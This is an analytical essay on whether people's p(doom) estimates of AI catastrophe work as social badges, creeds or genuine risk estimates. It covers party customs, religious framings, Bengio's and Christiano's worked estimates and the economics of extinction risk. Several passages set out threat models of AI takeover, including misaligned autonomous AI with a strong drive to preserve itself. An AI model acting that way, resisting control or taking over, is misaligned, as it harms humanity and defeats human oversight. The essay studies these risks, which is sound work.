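Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection predates the term's popularity. In the thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he says he spent two decades "yelling at nearby people" to stop trading made-up AI timelines at parties. Just as they seemed to be listening, he says, people invented p(doom) to trade instead, and he thinks it fills the same psychological role. He considers p(doom) a slightly less insane "marker of personal identity" than timelines.

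The comparison is good evidence for the badge view. If similar people at similar parties can replace one number with another and carry on, they may care more about exchanging numbers than about the subject. The replacement was not complete, however, since guests at the Berkeley dinners Andrew Marantz described were asking both questions in 2024. There is also a practical explanation for the interest in both. One of the thread's readers, who saw nothing wrong with either question, pointed out that timelines directly affect decisions. A researcher choosing between a project that would produce results in two years and one that would take fifteen needs some view of timelines.

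Yudkowsky then lists five problems with p(doom). He wants a probability of doom conditional on what people do. Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent without an international treaty and 10 per cent with one, and thinks a treaty is as likely as not. Their overall p(doom) is 25 per cent. The treaty would cut the risk by 30 points, which is the useful information, but nobody could work that out from the 25 per cent alone.

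He also complains that people who give the same number may have very different models of how things work. One reader illustrated this with two guests at a Bay Area house party who each tell the other the average of a set of numbers. Both say "seven" and assume they agree, although their sets may have no number in common. The exchange hides their ignorance of each other's numbers, which they were aware of before they spoke.

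Yudkowsky also says that these are rough log-odds, and that he doesn't force his mind to express its intuitions this way because doing so "may do violence" to it. This is surprising, given his famously high figure, and one reader asked for a fuller defence, since numbers also let people check whether their beliefs are consistent. He adds that most people lack the basic training in calibration and prediction markets needed to state such a number meaningfully, yet others demand it of them anyway. For example, Nicole Levin gave a figure at her San Francisco house party even though she couldn't tell which event she was supposed to be estimating.

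Yudkowsky's last complaint, the one people quote, is that the number's actual social role is "as some sort of weird astrological sign", which won't help people to think "in an unpressured way" about the factual questions that ought to come first. People should guess how everything turns out only after thinking about how hard it is to make a powerful system safe, who will build one and what governments will do. At a party, they announce a number first and then have a reason to defend it.

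Only this complaint is about group membership. The other four are about how little the number conveys, but they support it indirectly, because people who keep asking for such an uninformative figure are probably getting something else out of asking. That may not be a sense of belonging, though. One reader suggested that the question spreads because "p(doom)" is short enough for a tweet or a shouted conversation at a house party, and few better questions are. Another thought that anxiety drives the spread, and that tribalism is only one of the things anxiety encourages. Under either explanation, people could exchange numbers without caring much who belongs.

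Yudkowsky suggested asking instead, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" The commenter 1a3orn, who also dislikes p(doom), complained that Yudkowsky doesn't say whose policy he means or why it should be a single one, and thought the question might be more useful for forming coalitions than for understanding. If so, it would sort people at least as well as p(doom) does, since a guest who answers "a worldwide ban" or "nothing" shows which side they are on more clearly than one who says 30 per cent. Other readers found the question not punchy enough and suggested "What's your min(pol)?" and "What's your mintervention?"

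### Star signs at a house party

Levin describes P(doom) numbers much as people usually treat star signs, as a way to learn what type of person someone is. In her account, people with high numbers live hedonistically, take a lot of drugs and have "relationship configurations not seen outside Silicon Valley". People with low numbers are certain that AI will bring endless abundance and that everyone will be able to lie on the beach all day, paint and relax. One of her companions knows the numbers of famous people.

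These types are stereotypes, not data about how anyone lives. Levin names nobody who fits the pattern, and the one person at the party with a high figure is a working researcher with a new car. The types support the case as stereotypes, because a number can mark membership of a group only once listeners associate it with a kind of person. Levin reasons in the other direction about herself, starting with her temperament and arriving at her own figure of 20.

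Levin felt she had to answer, but Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, refused. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom), Nanda said he had little confidence in any answer he could give. He also objected to the "social norm" of asking for quick guesses, which he thinks makes the numbers look more important than they are. The norm he described presses people to answer whether or not they have an answer worth giving.

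His refusal can also count against the badge view. The writer who posted Yudkowsky's thread mentions Nanda among the prominent thinkers on existential risk who dislike the number, and doesn't suggest that declining harmed him. A group that required an answer for entry would be unlikely to tolerate a refusal. But Nanda already had a reputation when he declined, whereas Levin had been in the city for less than a year. Unwritten rules are often hardest on newcomers, who have no other way to show that they belong, so both accounts could be true of the same circle.

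A low number works as a signal, as does the high one King describes. In the comments on Yudkowsky's thread, 1a3orn objected that p(doom) tends towards "explicitly endorsed evaporative cooling, in both directions". Rationalists use evaporative cooling as a metaphor for a group that becomes more extreme as its moderate members leave, just as hot water cools by losing its fastest molecules. People with low figures will often say that those whose figures are too high should be ignored, and people with high figures say the same of those whose figures are too low. The result would be two groups, each hearing only from people with similar figures.

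This version of the badge argument is stronger than King's because it explains why an estimate near zero can be as much a declaration of membership as one near 100 percent. It also makes the question more like a creed, since the size of the number decides whose arguments people listen to. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, which argues that the figure has its uses, concedes something similar when it says that people may be unwilling to hold or share an unusual belief if they can easily see which beliefs those around them accept. These are all impressions from observers close enough to see the behaviour, and none of them says how often it happens.

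### A ritual exchange

Tim Harford, writing from outside the circle, points out that people make forecasts for reasons other than foreseeing the future. The most common is small talk. Predicting that Arsenal will win the Champions League starts a conversation and feels more intelligent than discussing the weather, though Harford calls it "cognitive snack food". Levin compared the p(doom) question to a remark about the weather, which suggests that at her party it no longer felt more intelligent than ordinary small talk.

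Forecasts also attract attention. He writes that the "AI merchants" certainly have it, and that they distract people from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Forecasts also build reputations, even when they are wrong. Roger Babson, an early twentieth-century economic forecaster, had little success predicting the economy with ideas taken from Isaac Newton, and did better by heavily advertising the forecasts that had come true. An estimate of the chance of extinction is even safer for a forecaster's reputation, because nobody will be left to complain if a low estimate turns out wrong.

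Some forecasts help people make decisions, such as those for traffic and weather, where there is plenty of data. But Harford warns that even an accurate forecast may miss what matters. Planners at a large mainframe maker once forecast the world's demand for computing power in millions of instructions per second. They hadn't thought seriously about whether that power would go into mainframes or into laptops and games consoles, so even a perfect forecast could have left the company making the wrong machines. Harford therefore doubts that the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) estimates is a good way to begin the serious conversations about AI that he wants people to have.

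Harford's list of uses for forecasts widens the case by showing that p(doom) would be an ordinary forecast if people used it mainly for social purposes. But a forecast can have several of these uses at once. OpenAI's employees had both social and practical reasons to share Emmett Shear's estimate. Harford offers no evidence about how often people who exchange p(doom) figures act on them, and "ritual" is his impression of the custom.

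### The religious shape

The p(doom) circle also has a ritual, the Secular Solstice, which nearly 500 people attended in Berkeley in December 2025. Royster reports in *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday* that its founder, Raymond Arnold, sat on the edge of the stage in the dark and told them, his voice breaking, "I don't think we're gonna make it." In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Ian Duncan (2026), a software engineer and critic of the rationalists, describes a choir of 28, readings, and chandeliers that went dark one by one as the songs moved from the distant past towards the future. Arnold, who helps to run LessWrong, has called himself a kind of "village priest". He put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50 per cent and thought the 2025 Solstice might be the last.

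This is the best evidence available that p(doom) belongs to something like a church, since a person with a high figure leads a ceremony about the end of humanity. But the reports don't describe anyone reciting a p(doom) at the ceremony or needing one to get in. Arnold first imagined a broad humanist holiday and tried it out on nineteen friends in a New York flat in 2011, with oil lamps and lightsabers. In the comments on *General thoughts on Secular Solstice*, a LessWrong post by a Christian who would like the event to change, one reader named a different test of belonging, calling the rejection of faith "an unofficial litmus test for full membership".

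Other writers find a religious structure in the beliefs. In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Ruby Thelot (2026) treats warnings about AI as old anxieties in a new form. Thelot identifies six stages in stories about the end of the world and finds an AI version of each. The world begins in a soiled state, which in the AI version means imperfect bodies and minds. A prophecy then announces that technology will set people free, and a tribulation follows as they lose their jobs and society is upended. In the fourth stage, humanity's survival is at stake because a superintelligence may not share human values. A divine power then intervenes in the religious stories, while in the AI version a few researchers solve the problem of aligning the machine. The last stage is utopia, with minds living on in a digital world. Thelot also compares the AI story with the Book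 of Revelation, casting a deceptive superintelligence as the Antichrist.

The scheme fits people who expect both a crisis and a paradise. It fits people with the highest p(doom) figures less well, because they think the story will most likely stop at the fourth stage. Thelot writes that in both narratives paradise cannot arrive without the cataclysm. But Yudkowsky wants governments to ban the technology to prevent the cataclysm, whereas Christians who believe in the Last Judgment don't usually try to prevent it.

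The philosopher Émile P. Torres deals with this difficulty by putting optimists and pessimists in the same faith. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for a bundle of seven overlapping movements that includes rationalism, effective altruism and transhumanism, the wish to escape the limits of the human body through technology. In RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres calls the bundle a "secular religion" that promises immortality, a paradise without suffering and a heaven "in the literal heavens", meaning the colonisation of space. People who die before immortality arrives can have their bodies frozen in the hope of resurrection. Torres grew up evangelical, found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole", and now describes themself as an "ardent apostate". On this view, doomers and accelerationists belong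 to one religion and disagree about the last days. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard who has written a book on technology as a religion, compares their disagreement to a dispute between denominations.

If Torres and Epstein are right, a speaker's p(doom) shows which denomination they belong to. This fits 1a3orn's observation that people at each end of the range dismiss those at the other. But RNS also reports two serious objections. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, calls the TESCREAL framework "highly polemical" and says it ignores strands in the history of AI that don't suit its story. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, thinks it is dishonest to group the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen with the rationalists. Brennan says Andreessen expects AI to change the world as the internet did, whereas many safety advocates expect it to be able to kill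 everyone or make them immortal. Given that disagreement, it is not obvious that they share a doctrine of the last days.

Brennan grants that the two camps have much in common, and jokes that what Lutherans hate most is "a different kind of Lutheran". Brennan has also regularly gone to parties where "half of the party thinks that the other half is driving humanity extinct". Such parties suggest that the people who attend don't have to agree about the danger, as they might in a sect, but do think the subject is important.

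Amodei, who thinks the danger is real, also makes the charge of religiosity. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he urges readers to avoid "doomerism", which he defines as believing that doom is inevitable and, more generally, thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way". He says that some of the least sensible voices rose to the top in 2023 and 2024, used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He also describes AI that turns against its makers as a real risk with a measurable probability, and his own estimate of doom is well into double figures, so he objects to how people think about the risk rather than to high estimates. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei also wants to look moderate, and in *On The Adolescence of Technology* accuses him of striking down anyone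 who speaks too plainly or seems too weird. Amodei has an interest in which views count as religious, because he runs a company that builds the technology and the extreme actions some of his critics want include stopping him.

### What a badge can carry

People who call p(doom) a badge often assume that the badge is empty. Algon's LessWrong post *Don't focus on updating p doom* comes close to this view. Algon also uses the word "shibboleth", but for the habit of greeting each piece of research by announcing that p(doom) has gone up or down. Algon argues that gossip carries little information, so people pass on the change in the number without the reasons for it. The number then becomes part of their identity and gradually loses its connection to their other beliefs. Algon draws a comparison with the board game Go, where good players watch which groups of stones are in danger and seldom think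 directly about the probability of winning.

Even people who want to reduce the risk disagree about whether the number affects what anyone does. *Cutting AI Safety down to size* argues that a 5 per cent chance of extinction or catastrophe is more than enough reason to try to pause AI, and that differences above that level mostly don't change what people should do. If so, a guest at 15 per cent and a guest at 70 have the same reasons to act, and the gap mainly shows how gloomy each sounds. A reader of Algon disagreed, saying they would act very differently if their p(doom) were below 20 per cent, because the main obstacles would be different.

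The same reader also found that hearing someone's p(doom) was an excellent way to tell quickly which parts of the argument they have and which they are probably missing, and so where a conversation should start. Yudkowsky complains that the same number can come from wildly different models, but he and the reader can both be right, because some numbers fit a wider range of models than others. The extreme numbers, which signal membership most strongly, also reveal the most about the speaker's reasoning. Yoshua Bengio reached his 20 per cent through three steps: AI matches human abilities, the technology is turned against humanity, and humanity fails to fend off the attack. Anyone who reaches 95 per cent by the same steps must give each one at least 95 per cent, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Anyone who reaches 0.01 per cent that way must think at least one step less than 5 per cent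 likely, and a listener can ask which. At 30 per cent the speaker may think all three steps about 67 per cent likely, or two of them certain and the other doubtful.

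## The case that the creed framing trivialises a risk estimate

Critics of the creed framing can accept much of what observers report about the parties. Guests do trade estimates, and some feel pressed to give one. The critics object that the framing replaces a judgement about the danger with a description of how people talk about it.

Rejecting a claim because of how people came to believe it is called the genetic fallacy. Alcohol damages the liver even if a member of a temperance society says so mainly because everyone at the meetings does. Ruby Thelot may be right that warnings about AI follow the outline of the Book of Revelation, and newcomers to Berkeley may well pick up a high p(doom) from their housemates, but whether AI kills anyone still depends on what engineers build and how governments respond.

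Few writers commit the fallacy outright. Cade Metz, for example, wrote "whether they are right or wrong" before calling the rationalists' concerns near-religious. The greater worry is that readers who are told an estimate is a profession of faith are unlikely to ask what supports it, because people seldom ask that of a faith. The same reasoning would also rule out the low estimates. Marc Andreessen invests in AI companies, so his estimate of zero has social and financial origins too. A critic who rejects a 95 per cent estimate because of the speaker's friends should therefore reject Andreessen's as well, and rejecting both would not help the critic judge the risk.

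Most people can't assess the technical arguments, so they treat the figures that informed people give as evidence, and it matters why those people give them. Suppose that researchers who have weighed the arguments announce a high figure 80 per cent of the time if the danger is real and 20 per cent of the time if it isn't. A listener who initially puts the chance of real danger at 10 per cent should move to about 31 per cent on hearing one of them. Suppose instead that people who want to fit in announce a high figure 80 per cent of the time either way. Hearing one of them should leave the listener at 10 per cent. So if the creed framing is accurate, it removes the evidence that a figure seemed to provide, but it isn't a reason to go below 10 per cent.

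Some also doubt that people who warn of extinction mean it. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that if the signatories think existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments.

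The dilemma is a good test of anyone who thinks the danger is imminent, but a weaker one of someone who gives 10 per cent over several decades. It also overlooks a common reason people keep doing things they believe are dangerous, which Katja Grace described in a 2023 op-ed for TIME. A race can reward one competitor differently from society as a whole, so a researcher or investor seeking fame and fortune may care a great deal whether Meta beats Microsoft, though it may not matter much to most people. Grace advised leaving the race where possible. An executive who stays in it may be reckless but still sincerely believe in the danger.

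### What a figure adds to "high"

Defenders of the question think a number reveals people's beliefs about the risk better than words do. One LessWrong user describes very clever people in AI safety who are so cheerful that an acquaintance would take them for optimists, though some of them think everyone will probably die. Asked how high the risk is, they say "high", but a climate scientist says the same about climate change. They don't volunteer more because they have said it a dozen times already, don't want to sound like propagandists, or find their technical work more interesting. Asking for their p(doom) usually reveals what they think, even if they first complain about the term.

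This is one person's impression, like most of the evidence about the parties, but it counts somewhat against the badge view, because people who want to display a badge don't normally have to be asked. It also fits what happened at Grace's dinner table, where most of the guests held back.

*In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that knowing someone's estimate helps a questioner choose what to discuss next. If someone who builds AI systems at a leading company answers 80 per cent, the writer can skip the argument about whether there is a danger and discuss what a person in that job ought to do about it. If the answer is below 1 per cent, the writer explains the situation from the beginning. The writer concedes that the number isn't very useful between two people who both know the basic arguments, and that they should talk about how the world might survive. But most people have never heard the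 arguments, and asking them what they believe leads naturally to asking why.

The defence is weakest where the writer takes a low P(doom) to mean that the other person is probably unfamiliar with the arguments, or is "maybe dumb in some ways". Yann LeCun has heard the arguments for years and rejects them. A group that takes disagreement as a sign that someone hasn't understood yet is behaving much as critics of the creed say it does. The defence doesn't need this assumption, because asking "why?" is just as useful when the other person may have a sound objection.

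The writer's own figure, about 80 per cent, shows the method working. The other 20 per cent comes mostly from the chance that the US government stops anyone on the planet from creating superintelligence until people know how to do so safely. A commenter noticed that this left very little room for research to run into a serious obstacle, which the commenter thought at least 10 to 20 per cent likely. The breakdown exposed this specific disagreement after one message, and the 80 per cent alone would have been much less help.

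A bare figure can mislead. One critic of the phrase imagines a pessimist who starts at odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will die out in his lifetime. He then learns of a promising safety technique that solves part of the problem, and his odds fall to 9 to 1. Asked for his p(doom), he says 90 per cent, which sounds like terrible news even though he has just found evidence that favours survival by a factor of 11. A listener would learn of that evidence only by asking what had changed his mind.

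The same critic has met people who think AI might kill 99.999 per cent of humanity but keep a few thousand alive for science or for trade with aliens. They give a p(doom) of roughly zero, since they don't expect extinction. "I'm worried about AI" is vaguer than a number, but everyone can tell that it is vague, whereas two people who both say 40 per cent may not notice that they mean different things. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) adds that there is "no scientific way to determine the odds", a problem that also applies to calling the risk "high".

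Defenders reply that people can say what they mean, for example "the chance that all of us die within a generation of superintelligence". Defining the question precisely does help. A participant in a forecasting tournament on existential risk found it frustrating to argue about a well-defined version of p(doom), but learned from it that the main disagreement was over whether AI would transform the world this century at all. Guests at a party rarely define the term, as Nicole Levin found when she had to decide for herself which catastrophe it meant.

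### Shapira's one bit

Liron Shapira asks guests "What's your p(doom)?" in a regular segment of his podcast, *Doom Debates*. He concedes that if nearly everyone put the risk between 10 and 90 per cent, it would be a waste to debate whether 30 or 70 was the better answer. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range. Some get stuck on whether such a probability makes sense, and others give figures like 0.1 per cent, which he considers crazy. Shapira therefore claims that the question yields about one bit of useful information, which is whether a guest is inside the range or very confident one way or the other. He calls it a "high-order bit", meaning that many of a guest's other views depend on it.

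A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If exactly a third of guests fall outside the range, learning whether a guest does so gives an average of (1/3) × log₂ 3 + (2/3) × log₂ (3/2), or about 0.92 bits. Shapira's estimate is good.

His example doesn't fit it, however. He says a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball became much clearer once Tegmark gave a p(doom) above 90 per cent and Ball one below 0.1 per cent. Both men are very confident, so a split between the confident and the unsure puts them on the same side. Telling them apart takes three categories: very low, in between and very high. If the guests outside the range divide evenly between the extremes, the answer carries about 1.25 bits, slightly more than Shapira claimed.

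How much the question reveals also depends on who is asked. It can be informative on a debate podcast, which seeks out people who disagree with its host. At a gathering where 95 per cent of the guests fall between 10 and 90 per cent, learning whether someone is inside or outside that range provides only about 0.29 bits of information. At Levin's party, in a San Francisco mansion full of technology workers, the people in her conversation gave figures of 20, 35 and 60 per cent, all inside the range. She reported that everyone there knew a person's number revealed little. By Shapira's own measure they were right, and in such company the question can be close to ritual.

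Scott Alexander and Shapira draw the line in different places. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), Alexander wrote that the most important debates for the time being were between people who put the risk at zero and people who put it at any other number. He listed William MacAskill's estimate as 3 per cent, which puts MacAskill on the same side of Alexander's line as Eliezer Yudkowsky but outside Shapira's range, with Ball. Alexander's line seems the better guide to who wants something done. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum puts the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6 per cent and still recommends an "everything and the kitchen sink" response.

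Shapira makes a bolder claim about Tegmark and Ball, that their difference over policy is "well explained" by their difference over p(doom). That may be true, but someone who dislikes regulation for other reasons has a motive to settle on a low figure, and we can't tell from the two numbers whether the estimate or the policy view came first. Some people also give a low figure because they think charging ahead would be insane and assume that humanity will therefore slow down. To anyone who hears only the number, they sound like people who see no need for caution. Their reasoning can come out in a two-hour argument, but guests at a party may never hear it.

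### Two estimates taken apart

Some published figures include the calculations behind them, which makes them harder to describe as professions of faith. The best-known example is Yoshua Bengio's 20 per cent, from July 2023. The press reported probabilities for the first two steps of his estimate but not for the last, the chance that humanity fails to fend off an attack.

Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, sets out a fuller version as a poll for experts. It has four statements, and readers supply a probability for each:

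- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance with a strong drive to preserve itself.
- D: given A and either B or C, existing defences will protect humanity.

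The risk is then P(A) × (1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))) × (1 − P(D)). The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, which is one minus the chance that neither does. The last factor is the chance that the defences fail.

For illustration, if A has a probability of 50 per cent, B 30, C 40 and D 30, the chance of at least one of B and C is 58 per cent, and the overall risk is 0.5 × 0.58 × 0.7, or about 20 per cent. These aren't Bengio's inputs, but someone could reach his total this way. A reader who thinks existing defences would hold nine times in ten need only change D to 90 per cent, and the risk falls to about 3 per cent.

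The formula implicitly assumes that B and C are independent. If the same lax conditions produce both, they will tend to happen together. With these inputs, the chance of at least one could be anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent, and the total from 14 to about 25 per cent. Bengio calls the formula approximate and suggests averaging the product over a range of expert answers, since nobody knows the inputs for sure. He also assumes no relevant change in regulation, so the result is an estimate of the risk if people don't take it seriously in time.

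Bengio doubts the defences because societies built them against human criminals, and because he fears that a single improvement in an algorithm could produce an AI far ahead of all the others, leaving no time to adapt. Unlike most people reciting a creed, he also hopes someone will change his mind. He says that he would "really like to be convinced" that there is no need to worry, and he asks readers to take the poll again after reading his arguments.

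His outlook has since changed. Goldman (2026) reported in January that his new research had made him more optimistic about AI safety "by a big margin". Lists of p(doom) figures that still give him 20 per cent use his 2023 estimate.

Showing the calculation behind an estimate doesn't guarantee that the estimate is sound. The partial defence's writer warns a commenter about the "multiple stage fallacy", the mistake of making a likely event look unlikely by splitting it into many uncertain steps. Ten steps at 80 per cent each multiply to about 11 per cent. Bengio's calculation has few enough steps to avoid most of this problem, but its inputs are still judgements.

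In April 2023, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, published a breakdown of the ways humanity could irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but smarter ones that they build do | 7% |
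| Most humans die for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

Christiano also put the chance that most humans die within the ten years at 20 per cent, with 11 points from a takeover and 9 from other causes. By "most" he meant more than half, so this isn't a probability of extinction either. In about half of his takeover scenarios, most people survive at least those ten years.

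Christiano's p(doom) is 15, 20, 22 or 46 per cent, depending on what "doom" means. Newspapers and lists have reported it as 10 to 20 per cent and as 50 per cent. A listener who hears just one of these figures can't tell whether it refers to mass death or to a bad government that nobody can remove. He also gave a conditional figure of the sort that Yudkowsky wants. He put the chance that AI systems built by humans would take over at 15 per cent, but at about 50 per cent if nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover, so he estimated that the effort lowers the risk by about 35 points.

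Breakdowns like this allow comparisons that readers would get wrong from the headline figures alone. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, has put his p(doom) at about 12 per cent and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9 per cent or more. These figures imply at least a 75 per cent chance of extinction by 2050 if doom occurs. Christiano's comparable figure is at most 20 out of 46, or 43 per cent. The two men's events and deadlines aren't identical, but Buterin has the grimmer view of what doom would mean, even though his p(doom) is much lower.

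Christiano warned people not to rely on these numbers. He said that they had half a significant figure and that he might answer 33 per cent one day and 66 per cent another. Only the 15 per cent for a takeover by AI that humans build had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. Another respondent, whose own estimates were close to his, guessed that the match mostly showed how little explicit numbers convey on this subject. Christiano's caveats make him a poor example of a believer, and it is fair to criticise people who repeat "50 per cent, Christiano" without them.

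### Small chances of a very large loss

The arithmetic supports what Grace told her guests, that even a ten per cent chance of extinction was unacceptably high. Ten per cent of eight billion people is 800 million expected deaths, before counting anyone not yet born. A disaster certain to kill a tenth of humanity would have the same expected toll, but the survivors could rebuild. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses this difference to separate catastrophic risks from existential ones. Nobody can learn from an extinction and put in better safeguards afterwards, which is why some researchers want to prevent even unlikely ones. Bengio told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that even a 1 per cent chance was "not acceptable", according to Fortune.

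Economists have tried to work out what such a chance would justify. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a planner who acts for all of humanity and must decide how much extinction risk to accept in return for the enormous growth that fully automated work could bring. In the model, the planner would pay a lot to reduce the risk, even if it is small to begin with. If the risk can't be brought down to zero, the planner may prefer not to build the technology at all.

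The result depends on how much good extra wealth can do. Suppose that extinction scores 0, life today scores 95 and limitless abundance scores 100. Abundance would add 5 points and extinction would take away 95, so the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of extinction is below 5 per cent. If there were no ceiling and abundance scored 950, the planner should accept any risk below 90 per cent. Growiec and Prettner find that their baseline result fails only if the benefits of wealth have no upper limit, a case that the economist Charles Jones examined in 2024. Even then, their planner would pay a great deal to make extinction less likely.

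This calculation is the best answer to anyone who thinks a p(doom) of 5 or 10 per cent is reassuring, but it can't show that the estimates it uses are right. If the experts' estimates are only professions of faith, the planner is spending heavily because of a creed. Being willing to pay for safety also doesn't show that anyone knows how to achieve it.

*We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* gives a reason to expect large estimates for dangers that people don't yet understand. If ten poorly understood hazards each deserve a 10 per cent estimate, investigation might clear nine and confirm the tenth. Most of the worry would then have been misplaced, although every estimate was reasonable at the time. A well-studied hazard rarely gets as high as 10 per cent, since research has already settled most of the doubt. So AI's place near the top of a list of risks may partly reflect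 how little people know about it. The argument is for people who find the existing case for AI risk suggestive, and by the paper's own account it doesn't apply well to those who find the case nearly decisive. It also doesn't show that 10 per cent is too high, and someone facing ten such hazards should still want to investigate them all.

A harsher reply is that multiplying a small chance by an enormous loss can justify anything, as in Pascal's wager, where even a slim chance of eternal reward is reason enough to believe in God. The comparison would also support the charge that the estimate is a creed. But the wager causes trouble when the probabilities are minute, and 1 per cent is far larger than the risk of crossing a road without looking, which sensible people avoid. Bengio also distinguishes "unlikely" from "uncertain". If a scenario is plausible but its details are unclear, he thinks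 people should try to clarify them rather than dismiss it.

Even if the stakes justify action at both 1 per cent and 50 per cent, the size of the estimate can still separate positions on whether to build. In the example with the ceiling, a planner should spend money on safety at both 3 per cent and 30 per cent, but should build only at 3 per cent. Whether to build is also the most fiercely contested question in the public argument. A drastic response also has drawbacks that the planner's calculation leaves out. In his FAQ, Bengio raises the fear that governments could use the threat of extinction to justify watching everyone. He replies that reducing the risk itself requires protecting democracy and human rights, because authoritarian rulers have nobody to check their mistakes.

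Some of those most worried about AI think the people who swap p(doom) numbers are themselves trivialising the risk. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, complains in a footnote that many people in Silicon Valley trade the numbers "a bit like baseball cards". It calls the habit ghoulish and says that even 5 per cent should cause extreme alarm, because it is far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field. A LessWrong commenter objected that the phrase "p(doom)" makes a meme of everyone's death, and asked how people would react to a catchy abbreviation for the odds of a genocide. Reporters who found the parties absurd made the same complaint. Kevin Roose made a point like the footnote's when he asked about boarding a plane with a 15 per cent chance of crashing.

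## Whether the numbers are sound enough to count as estimates

Someone who takes the danger of AI seriously, and has no objection to p(doom) as a social habit, can still think it is a bad number. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls it "a hunch with a percent sign". Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, complains that people present hunches as objective statistics and so confuse an anxious public. Both object to the number itself, regardless of who quotes it. People who quote a p(doom) often haven't settled which event they mean. That is easier to fix than the other problem, which is that they may have nothing to calculate a probability from even after they define the event.

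### One term for a dozen events

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King lists several things people mean by the term, including the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, or within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that everyone dies shortly after people build AGI (AI about as capable as humans across the board) or superintelligence. King says there are about ten other meanings, and that many people also use the term for nuclear war and climate change. He says the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI ever kills everyone, in which case Fridman's estimate of 10 per cent has no time limit.

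Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of arriving within ten years and a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. If it arrives, she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that people will lose control of it, and if they do, a 40 per cent chance that everyone will die. Suppose also that any disaster follows quickly. She can then give at least five truthful answers when someone asks for her p(doom).

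| What the questioner might mean | Calculation | Her p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction within ten years | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 2.4% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 6% |
| Extinction, if superintelligence arrives | 0.3 × 0.4 | 12% |
| Loss of control by 2050 | 0.5 × 0.3 | 15% |
| Loss of control, if superintelligence arrives | 0.3 | 30% |

Her highest answer is more than twelve times her lowest, although her beliefs are the same throughout. Two people who share exactly those beliefs could therefore argue over whether the figure is 2.4 or 30 per cent. The same number can also stand for different events. The chance she gives to a loss of control within ten years is 0.2 × 0.3, which is 6 per cent again.

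The ambiguity also leads people to argue about the wrong question. The difference between her 2.4 and her 12 per cent depends entirely on when superintelligence will arrive, so evidence about the pace of research is relevant to it. That evidence is irrelevant to the difference between her 12 and her 30 per cent, which depends on whether an AI that had escaped control would kill everyone.

One of King's readers imagined two people misunderstanding each other's p(doom). Alice says hers is 90 per cent, meaning that humanity will probably lose its power to AI for good but survive. Bob thinks she means extinction and answers that his own is 5 per cent, so building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that he thinks humanity will almost certainly stay in charge. In fact Bob thinks a permanent loss of power is 95 per cent likely and doesn't mind. Because they only exchanged numbers, neither realises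 that they expect much the same future but disagree about whether it is acceptable.

Two estimates by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic could be mistaken for a large drop in his p(doom). Wright notes that he once put existential risk from AI at around 80 per cent. In September 2026 he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Existential risk includes futures in which people survive without any say over what happens to them, and in the earlier online discussion Hubinger thought about four-fifths of the risk was of that sort. That leaves about 16 per cent for extinction, with no deadline, which is compatible with his later estimate.

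Geoffrey Hinton has given two figures for much the same danger, and they differ because of whose judgement they include. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives his estimate of the chance of extinction as 10 to 20 per cent, which is his all-things-considered view. His inside view, before he allows for the opinions of people who disagree with him, is above 50 per cent. Suppose a researcher's own reasoning yields 55 per cent and her colleagues average 3 per cent. If she gives one quarter of the weight to her reasoning and three quarters to her colleagues, she arrives at 16 per cent. Both figures are legitimate, but they serve different purposes. The inside view shows where Hinton's arguments lead. Anyone who averages many experts' all-things-considered views will count the same opinions several times, because each expert has already averaged in the others. Harford reports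 that Hinton recently told the BBC that 10 per cent was "not unreasonable" but that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

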